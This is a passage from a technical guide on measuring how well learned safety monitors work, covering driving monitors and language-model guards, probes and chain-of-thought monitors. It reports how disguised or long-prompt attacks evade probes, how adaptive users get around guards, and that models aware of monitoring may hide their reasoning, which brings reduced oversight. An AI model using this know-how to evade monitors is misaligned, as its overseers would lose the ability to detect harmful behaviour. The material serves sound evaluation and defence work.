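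For a run of n tests without a failure, let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and let p be the higher rate that the team wants to rule out. The worst prior places the favourable probability exactly at ε and the rest just above p, which gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used this method to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The target was a fatality rate one hundredth of the human rate. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a monitor, with an invented target miss rate of 0.1% and a claimed miss rate below 1%.

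| Method, at 95% confidence | Miles without a fatality | Errors caught without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no prior belief | 275 million | 299 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 83 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 569 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the amount of testing needed by about three-quarters, and weak prior confidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues justify their strong prior by assuming that simple, verifiable safety systems without machine learning back up the car's learned components. A learned monitor has no such backup, so 90% prior confidence in a miss rate of 0.1% would be hard to defend. The two methods also define "confidence" differently. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true given the prior belief, while the classical figure describes how rarely a bad monitor would pass the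 test.

Salako and Muhammad extended the method to a vehicle's safety monitor and found that how detailed the records are can change the conclusion. They compared assessors who know only that the monitor failed with assessors who know whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. Until the monitor fails, both need the same amount of evidence. In one example, the monitor first fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor with detailed records needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the other assessor needs.

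If the assessor also can't rule out that one type of failure practically never happens, a single failure of that type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because the least favourable prior places all its favourable probability on a monitor that never fails in that way, and the failure rules out such a monitor.

These numbers are enormous because the example's target allows only about one failure in 10 billion decisions. Ordinary teams should record misses and false alarms separately, because a log that combines them can make the monitor look better, even under a method designed to be cautious.

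### Trial operation

A team can collect evidence from real roads by running the monitor in a vehicle without letting it act, which engineers often call shadow mode. The vehicle records each alarm but does not brake in response, and a human driver or an established safety system remains in control. Because nobody acts on the alarms, they cannot cause rear-end crashes or change what happens next.

That second benefit helps with labelling. Once a monitor has made the car brake, the team has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad point out that the answer depends on the model the team uses. In trial operation, the team can often observe what happened. For a misread sign, a later frame taken at closer range may show what was on it. If the human driver intervenes, however, the team again has to reconstruct what would have happened.

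Salako and Muhammad recommend that the team record every decision the monitor makes, not only its alarms, along with the input, the software version and the driving conditions. They also recommend deciding the correct answer by a rule that doesn't use the monitor's score. They cite a large American field trial of warning systems that recorded video, and vehicle data ten times a second, so analysts could identify missed alerts as well as valid and false ones.

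### Auditing the cases without an alarm

Labelling every image from a trial is usually too expensive, but labelling only the images that raised an alarm can't reveal any misses. In the running example, the team therefore also has to label a sample of the 94,150 images that raised no alarm.

A random audit of 1,000 silent cases would find about one missed error on average and would have a 35% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the true number of misses could still be as high as 282 at 95% confidence. With 900 errors caught, 282 misses would mean a miss rate of 24%. If the audit finds one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 33%.

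Using the monitor's own scores to choose which images to label can uncover more misses for the same amount of labeling. Suppose 90 of the 100 misses are among the 5,000 silent images with scores closest to the threshold. If the team labels 500 images from this group and 500 from the other 89,150, it will find about nine misses, compared with about one in a random sample of 1,000 silent images. Each miss found in the first group counts as ten in the estimate. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from about 97 to about 51.

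The improvement depends on the monitor having given slightly raised alarm scores to most of the errors it missed. An error with a very low score is in the larger group, where each labelled image represents 178 others. If the team finds no misses among the 500 images from that group, it still can't rule out about 530 misses there. Sampling by score is therefore good for finding misses and estimating their number, but a firm upper bound requires many labels from low-scoring images. The team also has to give every silent image some chance of selection, because otherwise the audit could never reveal the misses with the lowest scores.

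### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal calibration on successful runs, described earlier, limits false alarms. Conformal calibration on failures can instead keep the probability of a miss below a chosen limit, and it seems to need much less data than the zero-miss rule. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it for a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects.

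In the simplest version, a team collects 99 errors that it has not used to build the monitor, records the alarm score of each, and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If the next error is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. The monitor misses the error only if its score is the lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 1%. This limit requires 99 errors instead of 299.

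This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the team might have collected. The team has only one set, and the resulting threshold may have a true miss rate above 1%. If scores never tie, the probability of this is 0.99^99, or 37%, and there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%. To be 95% sure that this particular threshold has a true miss rate below 1%, the team again needs 299 errors.

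Luo and colleagues note that if a fixed warning system catches all of 30 dangerous situations, this does not prove a miss rate below 5%, because the exact upper bound is 9.5%. Their method can still use about 30 examples to tune a system so that its miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% on average. They also show that too few examples lead to many false alarms. With only nine, a system that relies on the ranking of scores can't guarantee a 5% miss rate without raising alarms in at least half of all safe situations.

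*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor calibrated on 50 unsafe runs. Its miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit on 500 test runs. The robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) is calibrated on successful runs, so its guarantee covers only false alarms.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to occur in any order. A case from a new country or a retrained model would normally violate this assumption. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, because each new case only has to be exchangeable with the calibration cases on its own, and several new cases may still be correlated with each other. Luo and colleagues point out that such correlation matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but could matter a great deal to a company whose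 whole fleet might miss the same danger at once. They found little correlation between failures in two sets of real driving data.

When exchangeability fails, it is hard to predict how much a guarantee will weaken. Conformal prediction usually gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight business-forecasting tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the set contained the right answer fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks but gave little indication of how much that share had fallen on each. Reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee, but as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* notes,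 this requires knowing or accurately estimating how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

### What no interval covers

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which errors ended up in the test, but it assumes the labels are correct, and wrong labels can easily matter more than chance. At the 0.1% rate of wrong labels assumed earlier, as many as 100 images in the running example could hide an error that the monitor also missed. The monitor would then have missed 200 of 1,100 errors, or 18%, well above the upper bound of 11.7%. Kläs and colleagues include this worst case in their calculation. To show that a stop-sign model fails on less than 0.2% of images, they require fewer than 149 observed failures in 100,000 images if all labels are right, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% are wrong.

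Reusing a test set also makes a bound too optimistic. Suppose a team tests 20 monitors on the same 1,000 errors. Each monitor has a true miss rate of 10%, and their misses are unrelated. The best of the 20 will appear to miss about 8.2% of errors, and its calculated upper bound will be about 9.8%, which is below the true rate. The same thing happens more gradually when engineers adjust one monitor after each test. The team can avoid this by using the final test set only once.

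An interval also applies only to the conditions in the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that moves its cars to a second city after driving the 69 million fatality-free miles that were enough in the first. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the company's strong prior confidence applied to the first city, and it has only a weaker belief that the second is no more dangerous.

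## Testing monitors of language models and AI agents

Companies also use learned monitors with language models and AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as running programs or sending email. A team still has to choose a target, collect failures, set a threshold, and count misses and false alarms. Choosing the target is harder than it is for road signs, which have one right reading, because people can disagree about whether a request is harmful.

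### What the monitors read

A guard classifier reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and labels the text safe or unsafe. Many guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models that developers have trained further for this job. Developers can also instruct a general-purpose model to act as a guard without further training.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model, as Outside-the-Box does with image networks. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors that performed similarly.

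Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A reasoning monitor is a second model that checks these steps, and often the actions as well, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors for such behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools.

### What replaces a model error

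A guard that reads prompts usually looks for requests that break a written policy rather than for model errors. A request can break the policy even if the monitored model would refuse it without the guard.

Suppose users send 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 80 of them. A guard that misses ten of the 100 has a miss rate of 10%. But if all ten are among the 20 requests that the model answers, the guard prevents only half of the harmful answers. So a team can only tell how much safety a guard adds by measuring its misses on requests that the model would answer.

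Guards can also confuse rating the response with rating the prompt. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked the first version of Llama Guard to rate blank responses, which can't be harmful. The average probability it gave that they were safe was 62% after harmless prompts and 29% after harmful ones, so it was partly rating the prompt.

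The same action by an agent can be right or wrong depending on who has approved it. For example, deleting a database is routine if the owner asked for it but a disaster if nobody did. The monitor therefore has to detect whether the agent had permission, and it needs access to the evidence of that permission.

### Labels that depend on the policy

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which mistakes could cause significant harm. They had a language model, GPT-4o, label the data, then checked samples by hand. Two human raters agreed on 78% of cases overall, but on only 58% in a collection of prompts that often required cultural background knowledge. The raters agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than with each other. The samples were small, about 20 cases from each of six datasets, but they suggest that even a perfect monitor would appear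 to make many mistakes when scored against a single rater.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes three reasons annotators disagree. Some make mistakes, such as labelling the prompt instead of the answer. Some policies are ambiguous, for instance about harmful requests framed as fiction. And some annotators have different values, for example about sexual content. A team can correct the mistakes and rewrite the policy, but when values differ, someone has to decide which view the monitor should enforce.

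An example's label can change with the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. A picture of a couple embracing was unsafe under the strictest policy, although most people would consider it harmless. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a Polish text classifier, rejects the idea of a single correct label. It counts a text as harmful if at least 60% of annotators put it in a harmful category. If 59% do, an alarm for that category counts as false.

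Precise policies help annotators agree. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience judged whether an agent had permission for an operation. Given the same written policy, request and evidence, all three agreed on 186 of 200 cases. A team should therefore measure agreement between annotators before it measures the monitor. It should also report results on disputed cases separately, because removing them makes the test easier. McKenzie and colleagues removed cases with middling scores, so their results apply to fairly clear cases.

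### One hundred harmful cases in a million

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most of a monitor's alarms false. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is correct.

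Many published tests contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, so they can't show this problem. The table compares a hypothetical monitor's results on such a test with its results in use. In the last two rows, a second monitor reviews every alarm and confirms 90% of the true ones.

| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
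| One million conversations in use | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| In use, second monitor clears 99% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| In use, second monitor clears 90% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

The second monitor greatly reduces false alarms but raises the combined miss rate from 10% to 19%. The second monitor's false-alarm rate has to be measured on conversations that the first monitor flagged. These look more harmful than ordinary conversations, so a rate measured on ordinary ones would probably be too low.

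Harmful cases are rare, which also makes the miss rate hard to measure. To find the 299 harmful cases needed to show a miss rate below 1%, a team would have to label about three million random conversations. Developers therefore write harmful prompts themselves, generate them with a model or take them from public collections, but these prompts may not resemble what real users send.

### Guard classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

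A car company can limit its safety claims to an operational design domain, but a public chatbot accepts prompts on any topic, in many languages and at any length. Nobody can sample all of these prompts evenly, so a monitor's score depends heavily on where the test prompts came from.

*BELLS-O* (2026), an independent benchmark, compared 33 monitoring systems from 17 developers. On harmful prompts and answers, the best specialised guards detected 93–96%, about the same as the best general-purpose models, with similarly low false-alarm rates. The specialised guards were typically about five times as fast. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) had found that specialised guards often missed plainly harmful prompts that general-purpose models caught. Specialised guards may well have improved since then, but the two benchmarks used different systems and prompts, so comparing their results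 can't establish by how much.

Guards can do far worse on prompts that aren't in any public collection. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Its training data may have included the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder, since more than half of them presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its results also need some caution because it reports 1,445 prompts, but its sources add up to 1,545.

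A developer who knows the training data can check directly whether it overlaps with the test data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guard caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian-language test, but warns that this isn't an independent estimate because the guard had seen part of the test set in training. On another collection, the developers removed an attack category that overlapped with the training data, and the share of attacks caught fell only from 80.6% to 78.4%, although the removal also changed the mix of attacks.

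A monitor's performance also depends on the language it is tested in. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest on the English version of its test, where one open model reached an F1 of 98.56. A team that plans to offer a chatbot in Swahili or Yoruba would learn little from that figure and would need conversations in those languages, labelled by people who understand the local context.

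### Whether a guard's confidence means anything

Many guards output a probability, which a team can use to set a threshold or decide which cases a person should review. Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for nine guards on 12 datasets. The error averaged 14.4% for the best guard on prompts and 11.4% for the best on answers. Most of the errors came from overconfidence.

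The gap varied widely around these averages. WildGuard, the best guard on prompts, had a gap of 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another. The gap also depended on which model had written the answers. For the first version of Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. A guard tested with one language model may therefore need retesting before a company uses it with another. A single word could also have a large effect. The same version of Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" a probability of 18.2%.

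Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the guards' probabilities without retraining. Each helped some guards, but all three worsened the average calibration of the guard that did best on answers.

These guards date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work has found related problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average gap of 8.75% for its own guard. In its comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. It also reports how many errors each guard made with more than 90% confidence. This is useful because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer would never send those errors.

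Engineers may have almost no room to adjust the threshold of a guard that reasons before giving its verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which tested guards for text and images, 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had smoother scores, with a calibration gap of 4.3%.

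Thresholds may not carry over between uses either. *UniGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a small guard, one of them trained to give better-calibrated confidence. The researchers tuned a threshold for each on development data, then applied it to unfamiliar formats, such as records of an agent's actions. The confidence scores of the version without this training were not stable across formats. The paper also warns that such a guard can look accurate if testers count only the cases it decides with high confidence, because these may be few and easy. Testers should therefore report how many cases the guard leaves to someone else.

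### Probes on new data

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o had written. The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out examples of the same kind, but fell to an average of about 0.92 on six other datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with a chatbot.

That is still a good AUROC, but at a usable threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a probe with those rates would raise 43 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes can't work alone where false alarms affect users, and suggest using them to choose cases for a monitor that needs more compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended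 setting to the training data improved the probes noticeably.

A change in prompt length alone can ruin a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set all the thresholds on short prompts, then tested some of the probes on very long ones. Ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

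| Monitor | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
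| Another redesigned probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly affects the result. The attention probe gives some words more weight, but the same dilution can occur. The redesigned probe in the fourth row averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on longer texts, and the probe in the fifth row flagged most of the ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

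A single overall score would have hidden the attention probe's failure on long attacks, of which it missed almost nine in ten. On the paper's weighted test error, which penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, it scored 3.53%, close to the chosen redesign's 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues found no monitor that was best on every kind of data. The chosen redesign still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

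### False refusals in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, which is reasonable when almost all requests are harmless. They gave less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, which helps explain why the chosen probe flagged 6.7% of those questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. A low average false-alarm rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for security professionals, students and others whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

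*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that monitors exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines only those the first stage flags. In shadow mode on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%.

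These figures are shares of all traffic, and nobody labelled every flagged exchange to find out which alarms were false. They still limit the number of false alarms. At 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, so at most 500 can be false. A team can calculate this limit without labelling anything, which makes it one of the easiest useful measurements to take, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. The low rate also comes from a guard that covers a narrow group of topics. A guard that also covered harassment or medical advice would have far more borderline cases to judge.

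### Testing a monitor that reads reasoning

To test a reasoning monitor, researchers need cases in which they know something about how the model reached its answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses three kinds of test from earlier work by Guan and colleagues:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to detect the influence of the change from the reasoning.
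- In a process test, they set problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the route that the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, they know some property of the answer in advance, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model's decisions made use of it.

A common score for these tests is the square of the g-mean, which penalises both misses and false alarms. For intervention tests, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instead divides the share of successful runs that the monitor flags by the share of successes that the intervention caused, and caps the result at 1. This score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1. High "monitorability" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

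Random variation between runs can also inflate these scores by making an intervention seem to affect the model on problems where it has no effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one set of responses to choose problems and a fresh set to calculate the score, because reusing the first set would have favoured exaggerated effects.

Some tests of monitors fail because the model being monitored doesn't misbehave. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset for outcome-property tests, so the researchers had no misbehaviour for the monitor to detect. On the other tests, its reasoning was about as easy to monitor as the reasoning of Gemma, a related model.

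In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well, but a clear and complete explanation can still differ from the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues present their method as an addition to tests with deliberately evasive models.

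### People who adapt to the monitor

A person whose request is blocked can try again, whereas fog doesn't change in response to a car's monitor. If a monitor missed 10% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because some people will keep failing in the same way and others will learn from each refusal and share what works.

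The bounds in the previous section don't cover attacks by people who search for the monitor's weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do little against attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%.

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to find a weakness, instead of a fixed miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for serious weaknesses and counted how many they found per query. These people found 13 in about 695,000 queries to an older Anthropic system, and two in about 226,000 queries to a newer type of classifier. The newer rate is less than half the older one, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally robust, two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would be in the newer one about a quarter of the time.

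### A monitored model that changes

Retraining can change which errors a model makes, as with the driving controller that learned to avoid the crashes its monitor already prevented. Retraining a language model can also change what the monitor reads. A probe depends on the meaning of particular activations, which may shift in a new version, so engineers have to refit and retest the probe. A reasoning monitor depends on the model continuing to write down the steps that matter.

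*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, describes the ability to monitor a model's reasoning as a fragile opportunity. It asks which kinds of training make that reasoning less informative, and whether models that learn they are being monitored will reveal less. It also says nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given use. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

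A model's design may matter as well as its training. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

A team can watch for such changes by repeating the same tests during training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does this for two models, measuring both the squared g-mean and task performance. It includes only tests in which the intervention changes the model's output in at least 5% of cases, because a monitor can't detect an influence that had no effect. The team should use the same monitor at every step, since a better monitor could raise the score and hide a decline in what the model reveals.

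## Using the estimate in a safety argument

Judging whether a car is fit for the road takes more than a bound on its monitor's miss rate. Someone also has to decide how many undetected errors are acceptable, show that the test conditions match the roads the car will use, and answer reviewers who doubt either point. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out this reasoning in a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

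A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the people who write a safety case must be able to defend it. The table shows the parts of a safety case for the traffic-sign system, with an invented limit of 150 undetected errors.

| Part | Traffic-sign example |
|---|---|
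| Claim | The system acts on at most 150 misread signs per 100,000 images |
| Conditions | This model, monitor, threshold and camera, on the kinds of road and in the weather that the test covered |
| Evidence | A joint test of the model and monitor on 100,000 labelled images, a check of the labels, and timings from the car's own computer |
| Remaining doubts | Weather missing from the test, errors that cluster in a few drives, wrong labels |

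The claim is about the model and the monitor together, because the number of undetected errors depends on both. A change in any of its conditions can make the claim false. Writing down the doubts about the claim lets a reviewer check whether the team has dealt with each one, for example by testing more or narrowing the claim.

In a real project, the limit comes from how much risk people are prepared to accept. Kläs and colleagues start with the whole safety function, such as stopping at stop signs. One possible criterion is that the new system must reduce harm overall. Engineers then work out how often the learned component may fail, using methods such as fault trees, which trace how component failures combine to cause an accident.

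Safety standards don't usually give software a failure probability, because a program in the same state always responds to the same input in the same way. Kläs and colleagues argue that a probability still makes sense for a learned component. Some faults will almost certainly remain in it, and the probability describes how often the car will meet an input that triggers one.

This numerical argument is combined with a second one, in which developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A lenient target may be easy to meet, so the second argument requires developers to keep removing faults when they can do so at reasonable cost.

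### Counting the monitor or keeping it in reserve

A team can subtract the errors that the monitor catches from the errors that the model makes, which safety engineers call taking credit for the monitor. Alternatively, it can require the model to meet the limit alone and add the monitor as an extra layer. The numerical argument then doesn't include the monitor, but using one still helps to show that the team has taken reasonable precautions.

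Without credit for the monitor, the traffic-sign system can't meet its limit of 150 errors per 100,000 images, because its model makes 1,000. The system as a whole might still be safe enough, and Kläs and colleagues warn that ignoring runtime checks could keep such systems from ever being built. Credit also makes careful testing more likely. If the safety argument depends on the monitor catching 85% of errors, somebody has to measure whether it does, and reviewers can challenge the result. An uncredited monitor may never be tested thoroughly, because the argument doesn't depend on how many errors it catches.

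The argument against giving the monitor credit is that it lets developers accept a worse model. If the monitor then catches fewer errors than they estimated, the system exceeds its limit. The monitor could fall short because of a threat nobody listed, or because retraining removed the errors it was good at catching. If the model meets the limit alone, the system stays within it even if the monitor catches nothing. In either case, the monitor can still do harm by braking needlessly, so the team has to measure its false alarms and their consequences.

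Kläs and colleagues use both approaches. They count the detection of errors within the component's intended scope toward the safety argument, but treat learned detectors of out-of-scope inputs as extra protection that the argument doesn't count, because nobody can measure their detection rate in absolute terms.

### The calculation of Kläs and colleagues

The worked example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A safety violation occurs when the component overlooks a stop sign and gives no warning. The probability of a violation must be at most 0.002 for each stop sign, with 99.99% confidence.

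The calculation uses four quantities:

- q is an upper bound on the model's failure rate within its scope, which comes from testing.
- u is the probability that an input is out of scope.
- d is a lower bound on the share of in-scope failures that the monitor catches.
- g is the share of out-of-scope cases that some other check catches.

Kläs and colleagues assume that the model fails on every out-of-scope input, which gives:

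probability of a violation ≤ q(1 − u − d) + u(1 − g)

The first term covers in-scope failures that the monitor misses, and the second covers out-of-scope inputs that get past the other check. Strictly, the first term should be q(1 − u)(1 − d), but u is so small here that the difference is negligible. Setting the right-hand side to the target of 0.002 and solving for q shows how good the model has to be:

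q ≤ (0.002 − u(1 − g)) / (1 − u − d)

In the example, u is 0.0005. The monitor's 85 catches in about 200 failures support a d of 0.30, as before. Half of out-of-scope cases happen abroad, and the location check, which uses satellite positioning, catches 99% of those, so g is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The table adds these considerations one at a time.

| What the argument includes | Highest acceptable q | Highest acceptable q if 0.1% of labels may be wrong |
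|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope inputs as well | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Credit for the learned monitor as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Credit for the location check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The learned monitor raises the acceptable failure rate by about 0.0006, and the location check raises it by about 0.0004. Wrong labels lower it by 0.001, as much as the two checks together raise it, so a team might gain more from checking its labels than from improving its monitor.

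The table also shows the risk of taking credit for the monitor. Suppose the developers accept a model with a failure rate of 0.0021 because of the monitor, and the monitor then catches nothing on the road. With no location check, the probability of a violation would be almost a third above the target.

A system with the example's numbers would narrowly miss the target. Kläs and colleagues calculated the 200 failures from the target rather than counting them in a test. If a model failed on 200 of 100,000 images in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.0026, slightly too high even for the last row. To pass with the same credit for both checks, it could fail on only about 190.

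If the bounds on q and d each have 99.99% confidence, the confidence that both hold is at least 99.98%. But that figure doesn't cover u and g, which depend partly on expert judgement because how soon Germany will redesign its signs can't be predicted from past records. Kläs and colleagues ask for pessimistic estimates of these, but no statistical test can confirm that an estimate is pessimistic enough.

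### Proving something about the model and monitor together

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* gives the monitor a larger role. It argues that neural networks alone are unlikely to be good enough for safety-critical work, because people find failures in them too easily, but that a network with a monitor might be. In the extreme case, a monitor that rejects every input makes the pair completely safe but useless.

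The paper proposes a less drastic monitor, similar to Outside-the-Box but with boxes for bad decisions as well as good ones. The monitor accepts a decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box.

The proposed guarantee has two levels. The first limits how often the verdict of each box is wrong:

P(error rate in the box ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here, ε and δ are small numbers, such as 0.01 and 0.05. The second level estimates how likely a future input is to fall in a box with a clear verdict. The paper leaves it to future work to combine the two levels into one statement about the whole component. This would be fairly simple if the system rejected every input outside the good boxes. Only errors inside those boxes could then go undetected, and the share of inputs outside them would show how much availability the system loses.

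Collecting enough data would be harder. For the first level, one method the paper suggests is Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any error rate but very cautious when errors are rare. With this method, each box would need about 15,000 independent test cases without an error to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With the exact binomial calculation, each box would need 299. Either way, the team has to use different data from the data that shaped the boxes.

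Like the bounds discussed earlier, the guarantee holds only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. According to the paper, this guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never occur, but such a proof is infeasible in an uncertain environment.

Engineers who use such a result in a system-level argument have to consider what else might fail at the same time. If perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the car, an average error rate is enough. If they are related, for instance because heavy rain also disturbs the radar, the paper recommends a guarantee for the particular input.

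### A published case that relies on a learned monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator and brakes for pedestrians. Its radar finds objects on a collision course, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not. A learned detector of unfamiliar inputs, called a safety cage, can reject the network's answer.

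The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking). This can be fatal too, and the driver can't counteract it. Each danger led to a safety requirement. The safety cage exists to meet the second requirement, by rejecting false detections that don't resemble the training data.

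This changes the consequences of the monitor's mistakes. In the traffic-sign example, a missed error leaves the car with a wrong speed limit. If the safety cage misses an error, the car may brake for an object that isn't there, and if it raises a false alarm, it may cancel the correct detection of a person. A team that judged this monitor only by the errors it catches would overlook the false alarms, which are the more severe hazard.

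The safety case sets limits for objects less than four seconds from a collision. The recognition component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and may produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. At ten images per second, the false-detection limit allows one false detection for every 100 seconds the car spends approaching an object.

Another limit, on runs of errors, requires that the component miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of five-image sequences. This is stricter than the 7% limit, because a component that missed 7% of images independently would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences, above the 1% allowed. All these limits apply to a component that includes the safety cage, so testers have to measure the network and the cage together.

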